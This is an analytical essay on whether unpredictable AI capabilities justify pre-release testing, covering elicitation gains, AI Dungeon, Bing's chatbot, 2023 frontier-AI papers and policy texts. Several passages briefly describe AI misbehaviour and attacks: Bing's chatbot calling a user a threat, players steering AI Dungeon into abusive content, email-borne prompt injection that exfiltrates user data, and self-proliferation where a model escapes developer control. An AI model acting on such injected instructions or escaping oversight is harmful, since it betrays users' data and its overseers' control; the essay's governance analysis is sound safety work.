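The cost matters as much as the size of the gain. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Some of the fine-tuning they examined cost less than 0.01 per cent of the original training, which at that price would be under $5,000. A great many organisations could therefore afford to improve a model this way, even though very few could afford to train one 20 times larger than GPT-4.

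Davidson and colleagues conclude that a developer should test a model with the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound on its abilities, and apply restrictions before the model reaches a dangerous level. The size of this safety margin depends on the total gain from future enhancements. They suspect that returns diminish when people combine several enhancements, but they had too little data to check this or to determine whether the total gain has a ceiling.

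Results from 2026 suggest that the gains can still be large. For example, Zeng and colleagues built a harness that multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by about seven. This is only one benchmark, and memory between moves matters a lot on it, so the result may overstate how much a better harness would help on other tasks.

Developers do close some of the gaps between what models can do and what people get them to do. Many models now reason at length before answering without being asked, so prompting them with the 2022 sentence reveals little new ability. But people still have to learn how to use each new model.

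### What users found in released products

Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched a game called AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The first version ran on GPT-2. In July 2020, Latitude added a premium version built on GPT-3. According to AI Dungeon's announcement, the company had fine-tuned the model on data from the game. OpenAI was still vetting customers who wanted to use GPT-3 directly, but anyone could play AI Dungeon.

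Players soon found that the story could be about anything. One player used the game to test how sensibly GPT-3 would discuss ethics. *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent* reports that the answers depended heavily on what had come earlier in the conversation. Ganguli and colleagues describe the game as "general backdoor access to GPT-3" and write that it had the model's full range of capabilities.

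Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), called AI Dungeon a poor test of GPT-3. The game used a fine-tuned version of the model, blocked certain tokens, and let the model see only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. Latitude also had GPT-2 write the first passage after any custom opening, specifically to prevent backdoor access to GPT-3. Players were still able to use most of GPT-3's general-purpose abilities through the game.

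*It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (WIRED, 2021) reports that a new monitoring system showed OpenAI in 2021 that some players were getting AI Dungeon to write sexual stories involving children. The ability was foreseeable, since players had been posting warnings about such stories for more than a year, beginning in the game's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2. OpenAI had not been monitoring for them, and it had exempted Latitude, the game's developer, from the filters it required most customers to use.

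The "SolidGoldMagikarp" case is closer to a real surprise, although it concerns a malfunction rather than an ability. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were clustering these points when they noticed that the same strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing near the centre of the whole set. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered "distribute". An older version of GPT-3 responded to similar strings with evasions, unrelated words and insults. The usual explanation is that these tokens are in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text, so the model never learned how to process them.

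Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens into requests of this kind and found 374 that caused trouble. About 133 of these were "truly weird", and the rest were mostly fragments of ordinary words. GPT-2 had the same fault, so it had gone unreported for years, even though two people could test every token. Testing every possible input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer, because there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens and a normal prompt is hundreds of tokens long.

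Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology, caused a much more public embarrassment in the same month. About a week after its launch in February 2023, early users were publishing hostile and bizarre conversations with it, many of them long. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* describes several. When a student in Germany asked what the chatbot knew about him, it called him a threat to its security and privacy. It also declared its love for a New York Times columnist. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of consecutive questions on a topic. In an interview carried by KNPR (2023), Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi said that these were a handful of cases among many thousands, that about a million people were in the preview, and that Microsoft had expected to find some.

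Company testing exposed the Bing chatbot's hostile behaviour before its wider launch, though people often cite Bing as a failure that only mass use could reveal. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that during testing in India in 2022, the chatbot called a user "irrelevant and doomed". Users complained on a Microsoft forum, where the representative who answered seemed not to understand what they were describing. A senior Microsoft executive later said he had been unaware that early testers had these problems, so the finding hadn't reached the people who needed it.

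### A million people

In the same week as the Bing stories, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, spoke at a conference about how developers learn what their models can do. While training GPT-3, OpenAI had discovered that the model could write Italian and Python, which nobody had anticipated. The company learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said developers "have to deploy it to a million people" before they discover some of a model's abilities. The Day reports that he also worried he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that".

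Anderljung and colleagues quote this remark to describe what they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, part of their case for requiring tests before release. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG, quotes it to argue that rules which rely on such tests are not enough. The article points out that if a model never lies in a hundred tests, this proves only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations. Statistically, a hundred tests without a lie make a lying rate above about 3 per cent unlikely, but only in situations like the ones tested.

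Both arguments have merit. If OpenAI could miss its own model's ability to make websites, a developer that knows of no dangerous abilities in its model may still have missed one, so someone should check before the public gets access. But if finding an ability takes a million people, a small team of testers will probably miss it. If one ordinary user in a million would find it, a hundred testers who behaved like ordinary users would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

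Anyone who had asked GPT-3 for a website in JavaScript could have discovered in an afternoon that it could write one. It took a large number of users to find this ability because nobody at OpenAI had thought to ask, and a large group of users asks for almost everything. Testers can check directly for dangers that people can name in advance, such as cyberattacks, but dangers that nobody has thought of are much harder to find before release.

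Step-by-step prompting is a problem for this reply. The task was obvious and researchers had tested it many times, but they reached the wrong conclusion because they didn't know the right method. A tester who uses a poor prompt or scaffold to look for skill at cyberattacks could make the same mistake. Such under-elicitation is a weakness of any test that reports only what a model failed to do.

Developers have also used the point to argue for releasing models. In a 2023 statement quoted by Anderljung and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and called learning from real-world use a critical part of making AI safer. This argument is reasonable if the company widens access in stages, watches what users do and can still withdraw the model. It is much weaker when applied to publishing the weights, since the developer can't recall them.

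## The argument from unpredictability to testing

Researchers used evidence from both emergence and released models to argue for testing before release. Their argument depends on several separate claims, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

### The five premises

A full version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably forecast which specific abilities a new model will have.
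2. Some of those abilities may be dangerous.
3. Dangerous abilities can go unnoticed in a trained model unless someone tests it intensively.
4. Release is hard to undo.
5. Testing before release would reveal enough to change the developer's decision.

Therefore, developers should test models before releasing them.

Most of the premises rule out an easier alternative to testing before release. If forecasts were reliable, a developer could check its plans instead of the finished model. If dangerous abilities were obvious, staff would notice them in ordinary use. If release were easy to undo, the developer could watch what happened after release and withdraw the model if necessary.

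The first premise is about unpredictability, so it could be true even if every ability improved gradually rather than sharply. It concerns what people can know before training, and the 2022 evidence on emergence bears on that question. The third premise is about what people can miss after training, as in cases like step-by-step prompting.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because none of them covers the cost of testing. The precautionary principle could fill this gap. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a weak version, in which uncertainty about a risk justifies restrictions but does not require them. Under that version, the premises would show that a government may require testing, but not that it has to. A cost-benefit analysis could establish more, but it requires estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

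### Three problems that make each other worse

Ganguli and colleagues made an early version of the argument in 2022. They wanted developers to find harms before deployment through red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They suggested fixed sets of adversarial questions, long conversations with human testers, and prizes for outsiders who could make a model fail. They also wanted tools that search for new abilities, since a fixed benchmark only measures abilities that someone has already thought of. They proposed these measures as research and good practice, and did not call for a legal duty to test.

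They also explained why a company might release a model while knowing little about its specific abilities. Loss falls predictably with scale, so training a larger model is a fairly safe investment, and the company can have strong commercial reasons to build and release it.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues went further and argued that governments should regulate "frontier AI models", which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They based their case on three problems.

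The Unexpected Capabilities Problem is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, during development and after release. Many proposals for regulating AI focus on sensitive uses, such as law enforcement. Such rules don't help much if a general-purpose chatbot turns out to have a dangerous ability that any user can exploit.

The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers struggle to prevent misuse even of abilities they know about. Users find prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends them the user's private data. Whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the developer can't see. For example, a company and a propagandist may ask for very similar persuasive writing.

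The Proliferation Problem is that abilities spread quickly once a model exists. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one was vastly cheaper, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but users posted them on several websites within a week. Competitors also catch up without copying anything. DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks, within about seven months of GPT-3's announcement.

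Each problem makes the others worse. A developer can't design safeguards against an ability it doesn't know about, and it can't add them later to copies it doesn't control. One careless release could therefore give criminals and hostile governments permanent access to a dangerous ability. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation should cover a model's whole life cycle. They want models tested before release and examined by outside experts. They also want developers to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly after release, perhaps every three months, because new prompts and tools can make an existing model more capable.

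### What the 2023 texts support and what they assume

Two other texts from 2023 make largely the same argument. Shevlane and colleagues explain how to test for dangerous abilities, and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) surveys what researchers knew about the technology. The agreement between these texts is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven people worked on both the Shevlane and the Anderljung papers, and all three texts rely on the same 2022 papers for the claim that abilities are hard to forecast.

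Bowman gives the most support to that first premise. He writes that a developer who trains a larger model is "buying a mystery box": it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can't say much about which ones or how to prepare for them. He also cites a 2021 competition in which professional forecasters, who had access to experts and a cash incentive to be right, predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tasks over the next four years. Within one year, the results had substantially exceeded their forecast for 2024. The forecasters underestimated progress on two abilities they already knew to watch, which differs somewhat from failing to predict which abilities will appear.

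There was less evidence in 2023 that some abilities may be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the models then in use did not seem to have abilities dangerous enough to meet their definition of frontier AI. In one of their examples, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for highly toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But this was a specialised system, which their definition excludes, and the researchers were looking for poisons on purpose. GPT-4 is a better example. According to Bowman, it seems at first to have been able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and OpenAI had to put significant effort into trying to remove this ability.

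Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its developer's control and pays for its own computing power. They are concerned with extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers can use the list to decide what to look for, but it doesn't show how likely they are to find it. On likelihood, Shevlane and colleagues cite a survey, as does Bowman, in which 36 per cent of researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. The survey measured researchers' beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence of the risk.

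Researchers have since found more direct evidence. *ANCHOR* (2026) cites experiments in which 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, although it notes that such studies test isolated abilities in situations that researchers designed. An ability shown in a laboratory also isn't necessarily dangerous outside it. Anderljung and colleagues would call an ability dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk compared with what people could do without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

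All three texts support the third premise, that abilities can go unnoticed, and use step-by-step prompting as an example. Anderljung and colleagues offer the most evidence that a release is hard to undo, but it mostly concerns models whose weights have leaked or that competitors have reproduced. Bowman adds that some risks, such as those from unconventional weapons, may be impossible to deal with adequately if people discover them only after release. Shevlane and colleagues are less consistent on this point, because they want a developer to be able to restrict or end a deployment at any time, which would be of little use if release were irreversible.

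The last premise is that test results would change decisions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest how they could do so:

| Result of the assessment | Developer's response | Example of such a model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk very unlikely | No extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers simple school questions about biology |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for a year | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas |
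| Severe risks in some uses | Check who the customers are, restrict fine-tuning and ban some applications | An assistant that helps to develop vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | Withhold the model, protect it from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

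This shows that a developer would have a way to act on the results, but not that the tests would put a model in the right row, which is largely an assumption in all three texts. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and they count emergence among its limitations. If an ability appears only at large scale, tests on small models won't reveal it, so more depends on testing the finished model.

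Bowman is the most sceptical about testing. He writes that no known procedure can rule out surprises like the discovery of step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3. This would defeat the argument only if testing had to prove a model safe. A test that finds a dangerous ability in time is worth having even if it misses others, so the premise needs only a reasonable rate of detection. Bowman doesn't argue for a duty to test and says he is not making significant normative claims, but he expects that future models will warrant increasingly stringent standards and oversight.

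### Two arguments that do not need emergence

Shevlane and colleagues support testing AI by pointing out that governments require tests of drugs and cars before sale. The reason for those tests doesn't depend on emergent capabilities. A manufacturer's mistakes can hurt other people, so someone should check the product first. Deciding what to check is harder for a general-purpose AI system than for brakes, which have a known purpose. As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, nobody has a specification against which to verify such a system.

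Another argument for testing is that people can misuse abilities developers already know about. A developer that trains a model to write and debug software knows the model has skills that could help an attacker find security flaws. The developer still has good reason to measure how strong those skills are and how easily users can get around the safeguards. The Deployment Safety Problem mostly makes this kind of argument, which would hold even if developers could predict every ability perfectly.

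These arguments support different tests. Product safety is a reason to check that the model works properly in its intended uses, and misuse is a reason to test for specific dangers and to test the safeguards against them. Unpredictability is a reason to test more broadly, and to test every new frontier model, even when nobody has a particular worry about it.

If researchers could reliably predict that a planned model would be excellent at cyberattacks, they would have less reason to test it for unexpected capabilities but more reason to check its safeguards. Someone who thinks emergence is a myth can therefore, without contradiction, support testing models for their ability to help make biological weapons.

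### When testing is worth its cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 2 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability, and that releasing it with that ability would cause 1,000 units of harm. Testing costs 5 units and detects the ability 70 per cent of the time, and the developer then prevents all the harm. The example ignores false alarms, which would make testing more expensive.

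| | 2% chance of a dangerous ability | 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without testing | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of testing | 5 | 5 |
| Expected harm that the test misses | 6 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss with testing | 11 | 5.6 |

At 2 per cent, testing almost halves the expected loss. At 0.2 per cent, it costs more than it saves. In general, if p is the chance of a dangerous ability, H the harm, d the detection rate and c the cost of testing, then testing is worthwhile when

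d × p × H > c

With the numbers above, the threshold is a probability of about 0.7 per cent. If a good forecast put a model well below this threshold, there would be no case for testing it.

But a forecast only helps developers tell riskier models from safer ones. It doesn't make models safer on average unless developers change their plans. Suppose the overall chance of danger is still 2 per cent, but a forecast can identify a tenth of models with an 18.2 per cent chance each, while the rest have a 0.2 per cent chance. Testing only the risky tenth reduces the average expected loss to about 7.8 per model, compared with 11 for testing them all. With better forecasts, developers would therefore run fewer tests and concentrate them on the models most likely to be dangerous. If a forecast made danger nearly certain, the developer wouldn't need a test to know that it should withhold the model.

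The detection rate also matters. If the test caught only 20 per cent of dangerous abilities, the expected loss with testing would be 21 even at the higher probability, slightly more than without testing.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, testing would be worthwhile even at 0.2 per cent, with the same expected losses of 20 without testing and 11 with it. Someone who assumes an enormous harm can therefore justify almost any test without much evidence that a dangerous ability is likely. This is a reason to be suspicious of arguments that depend mostly on the severity of the worst case, but not to ignore the worst case.

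### Staged release

A developer could release a model to a small group first and learn from what they do with it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend doing this alongside testing, and widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when a limited first release makes sense.

In their model, a system can go to some or all of a population of N people now, and the decision can change in a later period. Let u be the system's value to each user, minus the harm that user can expect to suffer from it. Let h be the expected harm that each user's use does to every person in the population. Leaving aside harm to the developer, the best choice for society is to release the system to everyone immediately if u ≥ N × h. Otherwise, the best number of trial users is

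m = κ × min{1, (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))}

κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning about the risks. With a smaller number of users, m, the chance of learning is (m/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Λ is the expected future benefit of learning divided by the expected loss from letting one more person use the system now. If α is one half, doubling Λ makes the best trial group four times as large, up to κ.

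If nobody can reverse a release, Λ and the best number of trial users are both zero. When a release is hard to undo, the case for testing inside the company is therefore stronger, but the case for learning from a limited release is weaker.

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about possible risks before a wider release.

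In their model, harm is proportional to the number of users. This assumption seems reasonable for something like political polarisation, but much less so for weapons, where a single user could do serious harm. A staged release of an AI system that can help with weapons is safe only if the developer chooses the first users very carefully and nobody steals the weights.

### Limits on jumps in training compute

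Anderljung and colleagues also suggest that safety standards could stop developers from making very large jumps between models. A standard might limit training compute to a multiple of that used for the largest model "known to be safe", with an allowance for more efficient algorithms. Developers would then have a chance to notice abilities while they were still weak.

The extra compute required depends on the size of the steps. If each model could use at most ten times as much compute as the one before, a developer that wanted to use 100 times as much would have to train one model in between, which would add 10 per cent to the compute for the final model. If the limit were about 3.2-fold, the developer would have to train three models in between, which would add about 45 per cent.

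It's unclear how small the steps would have to be. Bowman writes that a model trained like its predecessor but at five to ten times the scale often does well at tasks the predecessor consistently failed. LaMDA's arithmetic scores rose sharply even though each model was only three to five times the scale of the one before. The limit wouldn't replace testing, because someone would still have to establish that the previous model is safe. It also wouldn't address abilities that users draw out of an existing model with better prompts or tools.

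### Liability

Instead of requiring tests, a government could make developers pay for the harm their models cause and let them decide how much testing to do. In theory this works well, because a developer that must pay for all the harm has the same reason to prevent it as society does.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. In the example above, suppose the true chance of a dangerous ability is 2 per cent but the developer believes it is 0.2 per cent. The developer then expects to pay 2 units in damages, so it won't spend 5 on a test, even though society's expected loss is 20. A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm could correct this, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

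They conclude that approval in two stages is best. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the system can go to everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, instead favoured mandatory testing combined with liability, which came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. The change shows that such results depend on the details of the model, although both versions recommend some form of compulsory testing.

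Unpredictability also complicates liability. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, liability for damage applies when someone could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk by acting differently. A developer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model would do. This defence would be weak if the developer had skipped good tests that existed, because foreseeability depends on what any available, diligent method would have predicted, not only on what the developer knew. Liability may then work better as a reason to test than as a substitute for testing.

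### Acting earlier, or preparing for failure

CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that testing before release comes too late, because by then a dangerous model already exists inside the company, where someone could steal it or release it by accident. Competition may also push companies to rush the tests. CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development starts.

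The worry about theft is reasonable, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with the argument's first premise. If nobody can forecast a model's abilities, it is unclear how a government could tell in advance which models will be too dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues admit that no rigorous method exists. They fall back on a crude threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, above which a regulator would assume that a model might be dangerous. This identifies models that deserve attention but doesn't predict which abilities they will have, and any fixed threshold gradually becomes less reliable as algorithms become more efficient.

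Governments can also prepare for the harm itself. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of Britain, which ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 but hadn't prepared for a disease like COVID-19 that spreads without symptoms. They recommend building government capabilities that would help in many AI crises, such as the legal power to shut down a model running on rented computers. So far they have assessed only 13 of 65 such capabilities, so their ranking of priorities is tentative.

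They also describe using tests as tripwires, which depends less on forecasts. A developer can commit in advance to specific safety measures if a test shows that a model has crossed some threshold, without having to predict when this will happen. But Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

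### Cost, concentration of power and regulatory capture

Testing takes the testers' time and delays the release, which keeps a useful model from people who would benefit from it. In the worked example, testing stops being worthwhile once the combined loss exceeds 14 units. Shevlane and colleagues add that testing can also create risks. Other people could use test materials to train dangerous models, and a company that sees a competitor's impressive results might rush its own release.

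Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation slows innovation, all else being equal, but reply that serious accidents, public backlash and uncertainty about future rules would slow it too. They "tentatively believe" that narrowly targeted rules can support useful innovation, and they suggest exempting models below the compute threshold and helping smaller companies with compliance costs. They estimated in 2023 that training a model at 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone, so the exemption would have covered nearly all academic researchers and small firms. The exemption is a good answer for those developers, but it doesn't show that the benefits of regulation outweigh the drawbacks for the remaining models.

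Companies could also avoid the rules by moving abroad. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever its developer is based. Companies are likely to comply because they want access to large markets.

Concentration of power is more of a problem for licensing than for testing. Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring a government licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, if the risks become severe enough. They recognise that this could entrench the companies that get licences, so they propose that governments watch for abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit systems. They also worry that governments could abuse the power to block models, and they leave open which checks and balances would prevent this. Requiring companies only to test their models and report the results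 would create a smaller barrier to entry, though large companies could still afford the fixed cost more easily.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is high in AI because so many of the experts work for the companies. Anderljung and colleagues recommend consulting academics and civil society, rotating staff between roles, and making officials wait before they take industry jobs. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that the regulator would oversee. Their argument may still be right, and people at these companies may well understand the models best. But a company can sincerely support safety rules that also hold back its competitors, so a regulator would need enough expertise of its own to tell which tests are worth requiring.

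## The argument in the policy and international proposals of 2023

Between March and November 2023, the argument from unpredictability spread from research papers to an open letter, a set of company pledges, plans for new international bodies, and a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union. Most of these texts mention that AI is hard to predict, but hardly any depend on abilities appearing suddenly. They focus mainly on misuse of known abilities, harm that crosses borders, and competition that tempts developers to neglect safety. Several governments then wrote rules, most of which use training compute to determine which models they cover.

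### The letter calling for a pause

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who now number more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

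The signatories hoped to end a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". People often quote this phrase, but the letter's argument depends very little on the mention of emergent capabilities. The letter uses the word "emergent" only there and doesn't explain it. The dozen works it cites on the risks of AI include neither of the 2022 papers on emergence. Its reasons are that AI systems were starting to compete with people at general tasks, that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control them, and that laboratories were racing to build them anyway.

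The signatories also objected to training the models in the first place, so their letter is not a case for testing before release. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to agree on externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that tests of a finished model's behaviour can't meet.

The demand also had a practical flaw, because "more powerful than GPT-4" describes what a model can do, which nobody can measure until the model exists. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess which training runs to cancel, probably from their size. No leading developer announced a pause. The signatories also asked governments to track "large pools of computational capability", which would be easier for a regulator to enforce.

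### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) starts from the principle that companies must make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public. This product safety argument doesn't depend on emergence.

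The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of a new model within the scope of the commitments. They agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. This is mostly a promise to test for dangers people had already identified. The word "emergent" appears once, in a commitment to share information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" with other companies and governments, which applies after a company has found such a capability.

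In another commitment, more relevant to undetected abilities, the companies recognised that their systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming" and promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who report them.

The commitments covered only models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 was therefore not covered, even if its developer had trained it on data that made it unusually good at chemistry. Each company had to judge for itself whether its model was more powerful overall. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reports that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came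 into force.

### Plans for international bodies

Proposals for an international AI organisation are older than the debate about emergence. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution*, suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would bring governments together and develop common standards. They argued that AI affects trade, politics and war across borders, so separate national rules would not be enough. They had in mind applications such as autonomous vehicles, autonomous weapons and personalised political advertising, and did not propose testing general-purpose models before release.

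*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) uses the history of other international regimes to consider whether a single body would work better than many. A central body might be more efficient and have more political power, but it could also be slow, and countries might be stuck with a bad design. This debate doesn't address how anyone would find out what a particular model can do.

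By 2023 the advocates of international bodies were more concerned with the models themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous capabilities create global externalities, which are harms to people outside the country or company that made the decision. Someone could use a model built in one country to design a toxic chemical or write malware for use in another. A state therefore can't protect itself by regulating only its own companies, whether or not the capabilities are predictable.

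Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. One would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Another would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third would widen access to advanced AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. Testing is only a small part of these proposals. A footnote lists risk assessments "before training or deployment" and monitoring after release for unforeseen risks among possible safety protocols, and the paper mentions audits and evaluations as a way to check compliance. For details of the protocols, Ho and colleagues refer to Anderljung and colleagues' paper on frontier AI regulation. The two papers have five authors in common.

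They do write that future capabilities are difficult to predict, but they treat this mainly as a problem for the institutions they propose. A scientific commission would have to assess risks that hadn't appeared yet, with little research to draw on, whereas the IPCC's most recent assessment used 14,000 papers. International standards usually take a long time to agree, and frontier AI might change faster. Unpredictability therefore makes an international testing regime seem more necessary, but it also makes it harder for negotiators to write down what inspectors should test for.

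*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, and each country would regulate its own developers to a common minimum standard. Participating countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to them. Civil aviation works similarly. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of countries that fall short.

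Emergence has a minor role in this plan. Trager and colleagues write that the dangers of misuse are greater because AI systems sometimes acquire "emergent capabilities" that surprise even their creators. In a footnote, they cite Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper and acknowledge newer work that attributes emergence mainly to measurement, but reply that models can still surprise their creators, especially when people build capabilities on top of them after release. Their reason for concern there is undetected abilities instead of sudden emergence. This change doesn't affect the rest of the plan, which depends mostly on cross-border harm and the fear that countries will weaken their rules to help their own companies.

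Under the suggested licensing scheme, a developer that wanted to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^24 FLOP, would first tell its national regulator about the data, training procedure and hardware. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks of the proposed system. Companies that train large models would need a licence, as would operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. These operators could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers.

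Some evaluations require access to a model's internal workings, which could help a competitor or a hostile state copy it. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators, rather than the international body's inspectors, to oversee the leading developers. This seems sensible, but other countries would have to trust the United States or China to judge its own companies honestly.

Later proposals gave testing a larger role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that sets a compute threshold. For models above the threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. Governments had some experience of testing by then, and the review cites the American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.

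### The Bletchley summit

*Frontier AI* is the UK government's discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and does not represent official policy. It separates the two arguments from unpredictability more clearly than the other 2023 texts. Citing Wei and colleagues, it reports that some abilities showed no improvement below a certain scale and then improved suddenly, but it notes that researchers contest the interpretation of these examples. It also states that users often discover abilities that developers had not anticipated. It concludes that "in any case" nobody can reliably predict which specific abilities a model will gain with more compute and data, which would hold even if none of the sudden jumps were real.

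The paper could have used better evidence for its claim that researchers and users frequently find surprising capabilities that testing before release had missed. Its example is a study of the "reversal curse", in which models that had learned that A is B failed to learn that B is A. This is a surprising weakness, not an ability. Step-by-step prompting, which the paper mentions a few lines later, supports the claim much better.

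The paper recommends further research but does not propose a duty to test. It describes safety testing as ad hoc, with no established standards, and warns that tests of behaviour can't explore every vulnerability. A model may also fail in new ways in situations the tests didn't cover. The paper therefore supports the case for testing while giving equally good reasons to doubt a reassuring result.

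The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is shorter and vaguer, as one might expect of a text that both China and the United States endorsed. The countries were worried about misuse and loss of control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They attributed these risks partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The declaration does not mention sudden jumps in capability. The "therefore" also doesn't follow, because people can predict things they don't understand. For example, developers use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss without knowing how the network works inside. But specific abilities were hard to predict in 2023.

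The countries agreed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. They did not define "unusually powerful", decide who should do the testing, or call for testing before release. The declaration expresses shared concern but does not require any country to act.

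The summit's discussions were more specific. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, including one on misuse and another on unpredictable advances in capability. As chair, the UK government listed evaluating model capabilities as a possible area for research collaboration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The UK also commissioned the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

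### Why compute became the trigger

Every rule needs a trigger, a fact about a model that determines whether the rule applies. If nobody can forecast abilities, a rule triggered by a dangerous ability would force developers to test every model to find out which ones they were required to test. Training compute avoids this problem because the developer decides on it in advance. For example, a developer that plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens knows that the run will take about 10^26 FLOP.

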